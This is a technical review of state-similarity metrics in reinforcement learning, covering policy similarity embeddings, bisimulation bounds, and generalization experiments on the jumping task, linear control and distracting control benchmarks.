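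*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows this with a small example. In a story version of it, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door gives no reward and leads to a room where the agent can get a reward of 3. The right door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room where the agent can get at most 1 more. The same action is optimal in both rooms, so the last rule in the table allows the agent to merge them. After the merge, both doors seem to lead to the same place, and the right door gives 1 more than the left. The agent learns to take the right door and gets a total of 2 instead of 3. The rule that also requires equal value would have kept the rooms separate.

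The harm depends on how the agent learns. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can settle on a suboptimal policy when the merged states share only an optimal action. Methods that search directly for a good policy may still work. In their small grid world with four variables, merging by action alone kept only the horizontal position, and planning then gave a suboptimal policy. Merging by action and value kept two variables and was safe.

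Requiring equal values can rule out useful merges, though. Jong and Stone also study a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. Until the passenger is on board, the destination has no effect on the best action, but it does affect how much reward the trip will earn. The taxi can therefore ignore the destination during the pickup if states are merged by action, but not if they are merged by value. Jong and Stone compromise by using the merged states only inside a temporary sub-behaviour, such as the drive to the passenger. The agent still uses the full state to decide whether to start one.

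The policy similarity metric compares the optimal actions in two states and, through its second term, the actions that follow. In the jumping task, nearly every screen calls for *right*, so comparing single actions would group nearly all of them together. The second term separates these screens by how long it is until the jump. The theorem on copied policies also depends on this term. If two states are at distance 0, the states that follow them match too, so an agent that copies never steps from a matched state into an unmatched one.

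But the second term doesn't restore the missing information about value. In the two-room example, the agent takes the same action in both rooms and the run ends, so the policy similarity distance between them is 0. An agent that merged the rooms and then estimated what each door was worth would still choose the wrong door. An agent that only imitates known optimal actions would avoid this mistake because it never has to compare the rooms.

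The metric doesn't fit exactly into the ranking. It is stricter than the last rule, because states at distance 0 always share an optimal action. But it is neither stricter nor looser than the rule that requires the same action and value. The two corridor starts are at distance 0 even though their values are 1.9 and 5.7. Two other states could share an action and a value but be at a distance above 0, because they call for different actions a step later.

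### Reward-based bounds between environments

Bisimulation metrics were designed to compare states within one environment. To compare two environments, researchers could pool their states into one large environment, as Agarwal and colleagues do for the policy similarity metric. The calculation then includes many unnecessary pairs of states. An earlier bound by Castro and Precup (2010) compared environments directly, but it covered only the transfer of an optimal policy and captured the effect of a single action.

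Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, put the direct comparison on a firmer footing. They prove that the distance is the same in both directions, obeys a triangle inequality that can pass through a third environment, and still bounds the difference in optimal value. They then bound the *regret* of a transferred policy, meaning the expected discounted reward lost by following it instead of the optimal policy:

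regret ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (largest distance between matched states) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · (regret in the original environment)

This bound limits lost reward directly and covers imperfect policies. But its distance term uses the worst match anywhere in the new environment, while the theorem on policy similarity needs only the distance at the agent's starting state. The bound can be very loose. If the agent matches each state in the first corridor with its true counterpart in the second, the copied policy is perfect and the regret is 0, but the bound is 20 × 3.8 = 76, even though an agent can lose at most 1.9 there. In general, if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, then once the largest distance reaches half of that maximum, the bound is at least as large as the most an agent could lose.

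The follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, also handles environments with different actions. It matches each action in one state with the closest action in the other, does the same in reverse, and takes the worst match. Under this distance, a room and its mirror image are 0 apart, because *left* in one matches *right* in the other. The policy similarity metric compares actions by name, so it would put the two rooms far apart. This is right for an agent that copies actions unchanged, but it hides a similarity that an agent able to swap left and right could use.

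The follow-up tested the regret bound on random environments with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials for each of three discount factors. The bound was above the true regret every time, while an older empirical measure sometimes fell below it. A much tighter version, without the division by 1 − γ, also held in every trial, but nobody has proved it. Random environments are unlikely to include the worst cases a proof must cover.

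Estimating these distances from experience with a guaranteed bound on the error takes a lot of data. For 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the formula from Tao and colleagues shows that about 6 million samples of every action in every state are enough to be 95% sure of an error below 1, where the largest possible distance is 10. An agent may need far fewer, since the formula gives a sufficient number of samples rather than a necessary one. The number grows steeply with the discount factor because the formula divides by (1 − γ)⁴.

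Tao and colleagues say their main limitation is this dependence on the discount factor, because most of their results divide by 1 − γ and become infinite as γ approaches 1. The bound for the policy similarity metric has the same weakness, since its factor rises from 19 at γ = 0.9 to 199 at γ = 0.99.

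## How is a neural network trained to place similar states together?

An agent can't compute the metric in a version of the jumping task it has never played. Agarwal and colleagues therefore train a neural network on versions where they can compute the distances between states, and hope that it will place new screens sensibly too. Their training method, *contrastive metric embeddings*, works with any such distance. When the distance is the policy similarity metric, the method produces *policy similarity embeddings* (PSEs).

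### From photographs to game screens

The method adapts a technique for learning from unlabelled photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) describes a program that makes altered copies of each photo by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Training moves the vectors of two copies of the same photo closer together and farther from the vectors of other photos.

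Doing the same with game screens would teach the network only that a screen resembles altered copies of itself. It would not learn to link a screen with a low floor to its counterpart with a high floor. Agarwal and colleagues replace the altered copy with the state in another environment that the metric puts nearest.

The network has three parts. The *encoder*, a stack of image-processing layers, turns the screen into a list of numbers called the representation. A *projection layer* turns the representation into the 64 numbers of the embedding. A *policy head*, a single layer of weighted sums, turns the representation into probabilities for *right* and *jump*. The policy head doesn't use the embedding, so contrastive training can change the agent's behaviour only by changing the encoder. The method for photographs also keeps the representation separate from the embedding, and the researchers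 discard the projection layer after training.

### One training step

1. The program picks two training environments, X and Y. The 18 practice versions of the jumping task give 153 possible pairs.
2. It takes an optimal run from each and computes the distance between every state in one run and every state in the other.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity, Γ(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)/β). A distance of 0 becomes a similarity of 1, and large distances become similarities near 0. The scale β sets how quickly the similarity falls.
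4. It takes each state y in Y's run as an *anchor* and finds the most similar state x̃ in X's run, which becomes the anchor's *positive*. Every other state x in X's run is a *negative* with weight 1 − Γ(x, y).
5. It computes a loss for each anchor, averages the losses and adjusts the network to reduce the average.

The loss for one anchor is

match = Γ(x̃, y) · exp(λ · s(x̃, y))

others = the sum, over all negatives x, of (1 − Γ(x, y)) · exp(λ · s(x, y))

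loss(y) = −log[ match / (match + others) ]

Here s(x, y) is the *cosine similarity* of the two embeddings, which depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The number λ sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when the match accounts for most of the total.

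### The loss for one anchor

Suppose the anchor is three steps before its jump, and X's run has only three candidates. With γ = 0.9, their distances from the anchor are the ones worked out earlier. Setting β = 1 and λ = 2 keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Candidate in X | Distance | Weight | Cosine early in training | Term in the total | Cosine later | Term in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
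| 3 steps before its jump (positive) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.9 | 6.05 |
| 4 steps before its jump | 1.385 | 0.750 | 0.9 | 4.54 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| already past its jump | 0.729 | 0.518 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Early in training, the match accounts for 1.49 out of 7.43, or 20%, so the loss is −log 0.20 = 1.61. Later it accounts for 6.05 out of 8.57, or 71%, and the loss drops to 0.35.

The weights control how hard training pushes each negative away. This push, the rate at which the loss rises with the negative's cosine, is λ times the negative's share of the total. Early in training, it is 1.22 for the state four steps before its jump and 0.38 for the state past its jump. With both weights set to 1, as in the method for photographs, the pushes would be 1.18 and 0.53.

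The weights matter most when an anchor has several equally good matches. Once the block has cleared the obstacle, every later screen calls for *right* until the edge, so all these screens are at distance 0 from one another. Only one can be the anchor's positive. If X's run has another twenty equally good screens, each has weight 1 − 1 = 0 and drops out of the loss. With equal weights, training would push all twenty away from the anchor, even though they call for the same behaviour.

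The scale β decides how much of the metric's grading survives in the weights:

| Distance from the anchor | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 1.385 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

At β = 0.1, the two larger distances have nearly the same weight, so training treats a moderately different state like a very different one. Two robot runs that will differ by one harmless step thirty steps later are about 0.08 apart. That distance has more than half the full weight at β = 0.1 and almost none at β = 1.

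One weakness of the formula is that it gives every anchor a positive, even if X's run contains nothing like it. Suppose the obstacle stands ten places further right in Y than in X. When Y's run begins, the block has more steps to go before its jump than it ever has in X, so the opening screens of Y have no exact counterpart in X. The nearest state in X is then always one where the block is already past its jump, as in the earlier table of distances, and training pulls the two states together.

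The factor Γ(x̃, y) strengthens this pull when the match is poor, because a small Γ shrinks the positive's share of the total. The pull on the positive is λ times one minus that share. If the positive in the example had a similarity of 0.25 instead of 1, the early pull would rise from 1.60 to 1.88. Variety in the training runs helps, because the same anchor is also paired with runs that contain its true counterpart, such as those with the obstacle in the same place and the floor at another height.

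### Adding the loss to the agent's own learning

The contrastive loss contains no information about which action is right, only about which states share one. In the jumping task, the agent learns the actions by imitation. The imitation loss is −log of the probability that the policy head gives to the optimal action, so it is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.05 at 0.95. The training program minimises

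total loss = imitation loss + α · contrastive loss

where α sets the balance. For an agent that learns from rewards, a standard reinforcement learning loss replaces the imitation loss.

With imitation alone, the encoder could memorise a jumping spot for each practice version. The contrastive term penalises this because the memorised features differ between screens whose embeddings should match.

### Fitting the distances instead

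A more direct approach is to train the network so that the distance between two states' embeddings equals their distance under the metric. Training reduces the squared difference between these two distances for each pair of states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced a well-known method of this type, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC uses a reward-based distance as its target and measures the distance between two embeddings by adding up the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. Bertran and colleagues also use a squared error, for distances based on actions as well as rewards.

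Squared error weights all pairs equally. Suppose an embedding places the three candidates from the example at distances 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0 from the anchor, where the metric gives 0, 1.385 and 0.729. The squared errors add up to 0.31, although the true match is clearly the closest. Another embedding places them at 0.5, 1.3 and 0.7, which lowers the total to 0.26, but the true match is now barely closer than the state past its jump. In a table for two runs of fifty steps, at most 50 of the 2,500 entries belong to states with the same countdown to the jump, so the pairs that matter most for generalization contribute only a small part of the error.

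Straight-line distance also can't reproduce some of these distances exactly. In the jumping task, a state *k* steps before its jump is γᵏ away from any state past its jump. Two states with different countdowns *k* and *l* are γᵏ + γˡ apart, which is the length of a path through a state past its jump. Suppose three states were each 1 away from the same state past its jump and 2 away from each other. In straight-line distance, the state past its jump would have to lie exactly halfway between the first two, and no point in any number of dimensions is 1 from that midpoint and 2 from both of those states. The sum of absolute differences between coordinates can reproduce the distances if every countdown has its own coordinate.

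Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, tested how much the choice of distance matters for reward-based methods. They let a small network stretch some directions of the embedding and shrink others, depending on the pair of states. With this change, a version of DBC did better on all four simulated control tasks they tried. Its score for making a two-legged cheetah run rose from 350 to 524.

Roh and colleagues also tried a network that could output any number for a pair of embeddings, but this much freedom was harmful. On a walking task, an agent trained with this network scored much worse than one with the standard distance. The network still reduced the squared error quickly when they froze the encoder so that the embeddings couldn't change, because it had learned to convert poor embeddings into the right distances. A small error is therefore weak evidence that the embedding is well organised.

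Reward-based methods like DBC also have a problem because they compute the target for a pair of states partly from the network's own distance between the next states. If the network maps every state to the same point, that distance is 0, and so is the whole target wherever rewards are equal. The error is then tiny, but the embedding is useless. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this collapse as a weakness of DBC, along with the opposite failure, in which the embeddings grow without limit. Contrastive metric embeddings avoid both failures in the jumping task because the distances come from a table computed before training and cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1.

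Even without a collapse, fitting distances may add little. Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder only to match a reward-based distance. It filtered out some irrelevant noise, but less than an encoder trained to predict its own next representation.

### Which ingredient matters?

Agarwal and colleagues tested each training method with each kind of distance in the jumping task. They used the "wide" layout, which spreads the 18 practice versions across the obstacle positions and floor heights. They also added randomly altered copies of the screens to the training data (data augmentation). The reward-based distance was the on-policy bisimulation metric for the optimal policy. The table shows the average share of the 268 test versions solved, over 100 runs with different random starting weights.

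| Distance | Contrastive training | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy similarity metric | 87.0% | 17.5% |
| On-policy bisimulation metric | 23.1% | 41.4% |

Only the combination of the policy similarity metric and contrastive training did well. Contrastive training raised the result by about 70 points with the policy similarity metric and lowered it by 18 with the other metric, so whether either ingredient helps depends on the other. According to Agarwal, data augmentation alone, with no embedding loss, solved 50.7%, which was more than the other three combinations.

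The differences are too large to be chance. The 87.0% and 41.4% results had standard deviations of 10.1 and 17.6 points between runs, so the averages of 100 runs are accurate to within a few points. But the comparison covers a single game with two actions, where exact counterparts are common, and this favours a method built around finding them.

Agarwal and colleagues think the failures occur because states with the same optimal behaviour end up with distant embeddings. The bisimulation metric itself wrongly assigns distance 0 to screens from the same step of two runs. Contrastive training then treats these screens as a positive pair and pulls their embeddings together. Squared-error training also fits these wrong distances, but they are only a few of its many targets, which may be why it did less damage.

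An embedding trained on the policy similarity metric with squared error doesn't reproduce the metric's correct matches. The impossible geometry of the wheel and the small share of matched pairs could both contribute, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings support this reading. Agarwal and colleagues took optimal runs with the obstacle in different places and plotted each screen as a point using UMAP, a program that maps long vectors onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. They coloured the points by run and numbered some by the block's distance from the obstacle.

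With PSEs, points with the same number lay together whatever their colour. The network had learned to represent the distance to the obstacle, the feature that carries over to new versions, although it wasn't explicitly trained to find such a feature. The screens also fell into two groups, before and after the jump. In the plots for squared error and bisimulation, points with the same number were scattered. UMAP distorts long distances, so the plots show which screens are neighbours more reliably than how far apart the groups are.

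### What a distance in the embedding means

PSEs are good at picking out the best match, but the cosine between two embeddings does not estimate the policy similarity distance between their states, because the loss gives the cosine no target value. In the worked example, the loss would keep falling until both negatives reached a cosine of −1, although one is at distance 0.729 and the other at 1.385. Training pushes the more distant state away harder because it has a greater weight, which tends to put the two in the right order but does not guarantee it.

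The scale also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.6 and both negatives have 0.3. At λ = 10 the loss is 0.06, so further training would change the network little. At λ = 2 the loss is 0.53, so training would continue to push the match and the negatives apart. A cosine of 0.6 could therefore mean a near-perfect match in one network and a mediocre one in another.

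Text embeddings have the same problem. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) explains that cosines usually rank sentence pairs in the same order as human judges do, but each model's scores fall in a different narrow range. A fixed threshold can therefore keep most pairs with one model and few with another. For each of six models, Tacheny fitted an increasing function that converts cosines into human ratings. A single threshold on the converted scores then selected pairs of similar quality for every model.

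A similar calibration could work for PSEs, with the metric's values on training pairs in place of human ratings. But an increasing function keeps pairs in the same order, so it couldn't correct a wrong ordering. Tacheny also found that the calibrated values shifted on datasets that people had rated differently. For PSEs, the equivalent of rating differently would be computing the metric with a different discount factor.

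It also matters which of the network's vectors one compares. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosines can be arbitrary when training fixes only the products of embeddings and not their individual scales. The 64-number embedding avoids this particular problem because the contrastive loss uses its cosines directly, but the encoder's representation does not. If one multiplied the representation's first number by seven in every state and divided the weights applied to it by seven, the policy and both losses would stay the same, but the cosine between the representations (1, 1) and (1, 0) would rise from 0.71 to 0.99.

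Finally, the training pairs come only from optimal or near-optimal runs. In the jumping task, the network never trains on a screen where the block has jumped too early and is about to land on the obstacle. The metric is defined for such states, because an optimal policy has an action for every state, but the table contains only states that the runs pass through. The network will still give the screen a 64-number embedding, which may lie close to that of a well-timed jump.

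## What did the original experiments show in unseen environments?

Agarwal and colleagues tested the policy similarity metric on the jumping task, a version of it with coloured obstacles, a linear control problem, and simulated robots in front of moving backgrounds. All four tests measured *zero-shot generalization*, or performance in environments not seen in training, without further learning. The tests date from 2021, and most of the competing methods are a year or two older.

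### Three ways to pick 18 practice versions

Agarwal and colleagues picked the 18 practice versions of the jumping task in three ways. In the wide grid, the versions were spread over the whole range of obstacle positions and floor heights. In the narrow grid they were close together, and in the random grid they were chosen at random. The other 268 versions were the test set.

Agarwal gives the average percentage of test versions solved over 100 training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

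| Grid | Augmentation and PSEs | Augmentation | Augmentation and bisimulation | PSEs | Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 87.0 (10.1) | 50.7 (24.2) | 41.4 (17.6) | 33.6 (10.0) | 17.2 (2.2) |
| Random | 83.4 (10.1) | 71.3 (15.6) | 33.4 (15.6) | 37.7 (10.4) | 9.3 (5.4) |
| Narrow | 52.4 (5.8) | 33.7 (11.8) | 17.4 (6.7) | 9.3 (5.3) | 10.2 (4.6) |

Regularization here means general-purpose measures against memorising, such as a penalty on large weights. The augmentation is *random convolution*, from *Network Randomization* (2019). It passes each screen through an image filter with random weights, which turns every pixel into a mixture of itself and its neighbours. The block's brightness may vary between copies and its edges may blur, but it stays in the same place. The correct action therefore doesn't change, as long as it depends only on where things are.

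Neither PSEs nor augmentation was enough alone. Without augmentation, PSEs solved roughly twice as many test versions as regularization on the wide grid and four times as many on the random grid, but still failed on more than 60% of the versions in each. On the narrow grid, they did about as well as regularization. Adding PSEs to augmentation raised the share of test versions solved by 36 percentage points on the wide grid, 19 on the narrow grid and 12 on the random grid.

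A likely reason is that the two methods block different shortcuts. Contrastive training links a low-floor screen to its high-floor counterpart, but with only 18 practice versions, a network can memorize each pair separately. Random filters make this harder because the exact pixel values never repeat, but the network learns that the two screens belong together only from the metric.

Adding PSEs to augmentation also made results more consistent between runs. On the wide grid, the standard deviation was 24.2 points with augmentation alone and 10.1 with PSEs added. With a standard deviation of 24.2 points, one run might solve a quarter of the test versions and the next three quarters, which matters as much as the average to anyone training a single agent.

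Adding the reward-based distance to augmentation worsened results on all three grids, including a drop from 71.3% to 33.4% on the random grid. This is probably because the distance matches screens by how far the run has progressed, and the matched screens often call for different actions.

### The narrow grid

The 52.4% on the narrow grid is the most informative number in the table. Agarwal's published map of the results with PSEs and augmentation shows that, on this grid, the versions the agent solved lie around the practice versions, and it fails further away.

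On the wide grid, most test versions lie between practice versions, so the network has to interpolate between familiar obstacle positions. On the narrow grid, it has to extend what it learned to obstacle positions and floor heights outside the range it practised on. Every training pair there links two screens from the same small region, so the loss doesn't determine where a screen from the far side of the grid should land in the embedding.

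The guarantee on copied actions doesn't help here because it applies to the true distance between two states, which the network only estimates. The narrow-grid results are evidence that this estimate gets worse further from the training data. A robot that practises in one warehouse and then moves to another faces the same problem as the narrow-grid agent. Without the layout of the practice versions, a PSE score is therefore little help in predicting how well the method would work in the second warehouse.

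Another kind of augmentation had already nearly solved a similar test. Tachet des Combes and colleagues placed the 60-by-60-pixel game screen at a random position inside an 80-by-80 black screen and kept it there for the whole run. This raised their agent's result from 36 to as many as 1,263 of the 1,265 test versions, or 99.8%. The agent could also jump two obstacles in a row, which it had never met in training. Its 99.8% isn't directly comparable with the later agent's 87.0%, because the tests had different numbers of versions and the earlier agent learned from rewards while the later one learned by imitation.

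Shifting works so well because its designer already knew that only the gap between block and obstacle matters, and that moving the whole picture leaves the gap unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues' method doesn't require the designer to know this, but it does require the optimal actions for every practice version.

### When colour decides the action

In the coloured version of the task, the block must jump over a red obstacle and run into a green one. Agarwal and colleagues report that augmentation alone solved 6.2% of the test versions with red obstacles, and PSEs alone solved 37.9%.

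The red versions are the harder test, because the agent has to notice the colour and jump at exactly the right point. To hit a green obstacle, it only has to keep moving right.

Random convolution hides an obstacle's original colour. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the filter mixes them with random weights, so a red or green obstacle may come out blue in one copy and yellow in another. If the program draws the weights for the red and green values in the same way, altered screens with a red obstacle look the same on average as those with a green one. The network then sees the same picture at the jumping point with two different labels, *jump* and *right*. If both colours are equally common in training, the best it can do is give each action a probability of 0.5, and its imitation loss at that screen can't fall below 0.69. Either action is wrong for one of the colours.

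The policy similarity metric treats the two colours differently because their action sequences differ. Suppose two screens differ only in the colour of the obstacle, and both are *k* steps before the jumping point. The optimal actions agree until step *k*, when one agent jumps and the other keeps going, so the distance between the screens is γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.35 ten steps before the jumping point and 1 at the point itself. Contrastive training therefore pushes the screens further apart as the jumping point approaches, and because they differ only in colour, the encoder has to preserve colour information.

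The metric also produces an unexpected match. On any screen with a green obstacle, and on a screen where the block has already cleared a red one, the optimal behaviour is to move right until the end. The distance between these screens is 0, so training pulls their representations together. To choose an action, the agent doesn't need to distinguish an obstacle it is allowed to hit from one it has already passed.

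With a success rate of 37.9%, the agent still crashed in more than three out of five red versions. That rate is close to what PSEs achieved without augmentation on the wide and random grids of the original task, so colour seems to have lowered their success rate only slightly. The augmentation that would have raised the result in the original task lowers it here, so whoever chooses it has to know beforehand that colour is irrelevant. Shifting the screen would have kept the colour, but it would fail in a game where the right action depends on something's absolute position on the screen.

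### Distractors that look useful

An agent can also rely on features that predict the right action in training but not elsewhere. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and found that it had learned to look at the timer and scoreboard in the corner, which change steadily as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training score. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the score on unseen levels rose by about 10%.

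They then built a small mathematical problem with the same flaw, and Agarwal and colleagues used a harder version of it. A system has a hidden state *s*, a list of numbers that changes from step to step according to

next state = A·s + B·a

where *a* is the agent's action and A and B are fixed matrices. The agent pays a cost at every step that grows with the square of the state and the square of the action, so it should bring the state to zero without pushing too hard. This is a standard problem in control engineering, the *linear quadratic regulator*, and engineers can calculate its optimal policy exactly.

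The agent observes *s* only through a long list of numbers in two blocks. The useful block is a copy of *s* scrambled the same way in every environment. The distractor block, usually much longer, is also a copy of *s*, but each environment scrambles it differently. Within one environment, each block contains everything the agent needs, but what the agent learned about the distractors doesn't help it in a new environment.

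Song and colleagues show that a single training environment can't determine which block a policy should use. A policy that takes a share α of its action from the useful block and 1 − α from the distractors is perfect in that environment for every α, but it is optimal in all environments only when α = 1.

Agarwal and colleagues made policies more prone to rely on the distractors by scaling the values in the useful block down to a tenth. A policy then needs weights ten times as large to get the same action from that block. In ordinary linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If α is the share of the action that comes from the useful block, that sum is proportional to 100α² + (1 − α)², which is smallest at α = 1/101. The learner would therefore take 99% of its action from the distractors, compared with half if the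 blocks had the same scale. The control problem isn't a regression, so these shares only indicate the direction of the effect.

The baselines were designed for this kind of problem. Song and colleagues had found that a policy relies less on distractors when it is given redundant linear layers, even though these don't let it express anything new. In *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020), each training environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. Each policy is updated in turn to improve that average in its own environment, which favours features that work everywhere. With equally sized blocks, 1,000 distractors and two training environments, the method had a cost of 71.3 in a new environment, compared with 97.7 for plain gradient descent and 32.1 for a policy that could see the hidden state. With ten training environments, the best variant had a cost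 of 43.2.

In the harder version, Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the difference in cost between the learned policy and one that sees the hidden state. The baselines had errors of 25 to 33, while matching states by the policy similarity metric gave an error of about 0.03.

The metric works so well here because it depends only on the hidden state. In the system from *Invariant Policy Optimization*, A is a random orthogonal matrix, in effect a rotation, and the best action turns out to be −0.618 times the rotated state. It shrinks the state to 0.382 of its length at each step. If DIST is the straight-line distance between two actions and γ = 0.9, the policy similarity distance between any two observations is

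0.618 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.382) ≈ 0.94

times the straight-line distance between their hidden states. The distractors don't appear in it at all. Two observations from different environments are at distance 0 exactly when they come from the same hidden state.

Training then pulls the representations of such pairs together. The two observations have identical useful blocks but different distractor blocks, so only weight on the distractors can make their representations differ. It usually does, and training penalises that difference.

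Even after matching, a feature can still depend on the distractors, because some combinations of them give the same number in both training environments. With 20 hidden variables, a match between two environments puts only 20 conditions on the feature's 1,000 distractor weights. Each further environment adds 20 conditions, so ruling out all such combinations would take 51 environments. The error of 0.03 implies that the trained policies hardly used these combinations, though matching alone doesn't explain why.

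The result shows what the metric can do under ideal conditions, where the optimal policy is known exactly, each state has its own optimal action, and every hidden state that occurs in one environment can occur in the others. None of these conditions holds for robots that learn from camera images.

### Robots in front of moving videos

The last test used the benchmark from *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021). It takes six standard tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged walker walk or swinging a pole upright on a cart, and adds irrelevant changes to the camera picture without changing the physics. For the background changes, videos of real scenes play behind the body. Each run starts at a random frame of a random video, which plays to its end and then backwards so that the picture never jumps.

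Background changes hurt an agent's performance more than one might expect. Stone and colleagues trained agents on a plain background, then blended a video into it. Even their best agents lost half their score when the video made up less than a tenth of the blended image.

Agarwal and colleagues trained on 2 background videos and tested on 30 others, with five training runs for each task. They compared PSEs with DrQ, a method that shows the agent randomly cropped copies of each camera image and averages its value estimates over them. Their own agent added the contrastive loss to DrQ. In this test it learned from rewards without being given the optimal actions, so they calculated the metric from a policy they had trained beforehand.

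The agent with PSEs benefits from a pretrained policy that plain DrQ never sees. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran each method twice, once from random weights and once from the pretrained policy's weights. In the walking task, where the maximum score is 1,000, the average from random weights was about 790 with PSEs and about 550 without. Starting from the pretrained weights raised these averages to about 830 and 710. Plain DrQ could therefore make up about two thirds of the original 240-point gap by reusing the pretrained weights, without any similarity metric.

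In the cheetah-running task, plain DrQ scored about 220 with or without pretrained weights. Adding PSEs raised the score to about 310 when training started from random weights and 280 when it started from pretrained ones. In an easy reaching task, DrQ already scored above 900, so there was little left to gain.

In tests by Stone and colleagues, DrQ scored 546 in the cheetah task on a plain background, so PSEs recovered a little over a quarter of the points lost to the video backgrounds. The comparison is rough because each group ran its own version of DrQ. In the walking task, their DrQ averaged only 711 without any distraction, less than PSEs scored with distractions, and the standard error of that average was 171 points. With five runs per task, an average can easily be off by more than the gain in some of these comparisons, so the gains are more convincing as a pattern over six tasks than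 in any one of them.

The number of training videos also matters. Stone and colleagues found that agents trained with more videos did better on unseen ones, until the improvement levelled off. PSEs may therefore be most useful when there are few training backgrounds. This test used only two, so it can't show how much of the advantage would remain with thirty.

The 2021 test left out the benchmark's changes to body colour and camera position. Combining these with new backgrounds can lower scores more than their separate effects would predict. In the easiest setting with moving distractions, Stone and colleagues found that DrQ kept 72% of its score with camera changes alone, all of it with colour changes alone and 63% with background videos alone. If the effects were independent, it would keep about 46% with all three, but it kept 25%. A method that copes with new backgrounds may still do poorly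 when the camera moves too.

### What stayed the same

In all four tests, the rules of the task were the same in training and testing. The backgrounds and distractors change only what the agent sees, so a policy that reads the hidden state correctly is already optimal in the new environment. In the jumping task, the agent also has to time its jump differently when the obstacle moves, but it makes the same jump at the same distance from the obstacle. In the coloured version, the colour does change the right action, but both colours appeared in training, so the agent had already seen each rule.

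No test required behaviour the agent had never practised, such as clearing an obstacle that takes two jumps or crossing a floor that slows the block down. The metric would help little in such a case, since no training state would be close to the new one. *Invariant Policy Optimization* reports a generalization test that changed the physics. A robot learned to open doors with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, and it still opened 99% of doors at a friction of 1.1 and 81% at 1.5. Agarwal and colleagues ran no comparable test, so their results support claims about new appearances and positions but not about changes in physics.

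All four tests also depended on good policies for the training environments. Agarwal and colleagues knew the optimal actions in the two jumping tasks, and a formula gives them in linear control. For the simulated robots, they first had to train a policy with DrQ and build the metric from it. The embeddings therefore help transfer a skill that an agent has already learned in each training environment. Learning it is easy in a simulator that can run the same task against any background, but much harder for a robot that learns in people's homes, where nobody has an optimal run for each kitchen. The method still worked in the jumping task when the metric was built from policies that often chose a random action, but those policies were still most likely to choose the right action in every state.

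## Have later studies confirmed the gains?

Later studies have only partly confirmed the gains. They show that an action-based distance can help an agent ignore distractions, but the gain is large on some tasks and small on others. Reward-based distances also now match action-based ones on the benchmark with moving backgrounds.

### Adding a moving camera

In the 2021 tests on simulated robots, the camera stayed still. Bertran and colleagues used the same six tasks, again with 2 background videos for training and 30 for testing, but let the camera move and change its angle during the run. They trained each agent for 2 million steps and repeated every experiment five times. All the agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions. Plain SAC averaged 109 out of a possible 1,000 over the six tasks, and DrQ, which adds random cropping, averaged 289.

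They then added either a reward-based distance from DBC or an action-based distance modelled on the policy similarity metric. They tested each with and without their shared-noise correction, which ensures that a state's distance to itself is zero.

| Task | DrQ alone | Reward-based | Reward-based, corrected | Action-based | Action-based, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 311 | 132 | 735 | 563 | 683 |
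| Swing up a pole on a cart | 229 | 207 | 270 | 248 | 280 |
| Run (cheetah) | 145 | 134 | 146 | 161 | 175 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 293 | 144 | 487 | 348 | 354 |
| Reach a target | 613 | 410 | 574 | 680 | 666 |
| Walk | 142 | 150 | 472 | 379 | 364 |
| Average | 289 | 196 | 447 | 397 | 420 |

The uncorrected action-based distance raised the average by 108 points, but three quarters of the gain came from the ball-in-cup and walking tasks. On the other four tasks it added between 16 and 67 points.

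With five runs per task, this pattern could be luck, especially for the ball in the cup, where DrQ's scores had a standard deviation of 181 points. But the same two tasks stood out when Bertran and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with hidden layers about a fifth of the size. The action-based agent scored 608 against 261 on the ball task and 378 against 150 on walking, and gained at most 35 points on any other task. Bertran and colleagues don't know why the gains are so much larger on some tasks.

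Bertran and colleagues tuned how strongly each distance affects training and reported only the best setting, while plain DrQ has no such setting to tune. This favours the distances and could account for some of the smallest gains, but it probably doesn't explain a score that more than doubles.

### Actions against rewards

Before the correction, the action-based distance looked much better than the reward-based one, which made the agent score lower than plain DrQ on five of the six tasks. The correction more than doubled the reward-based distance's average score and barely changed the action-based one's. The two then scored about the same, each ahead on three tasks.

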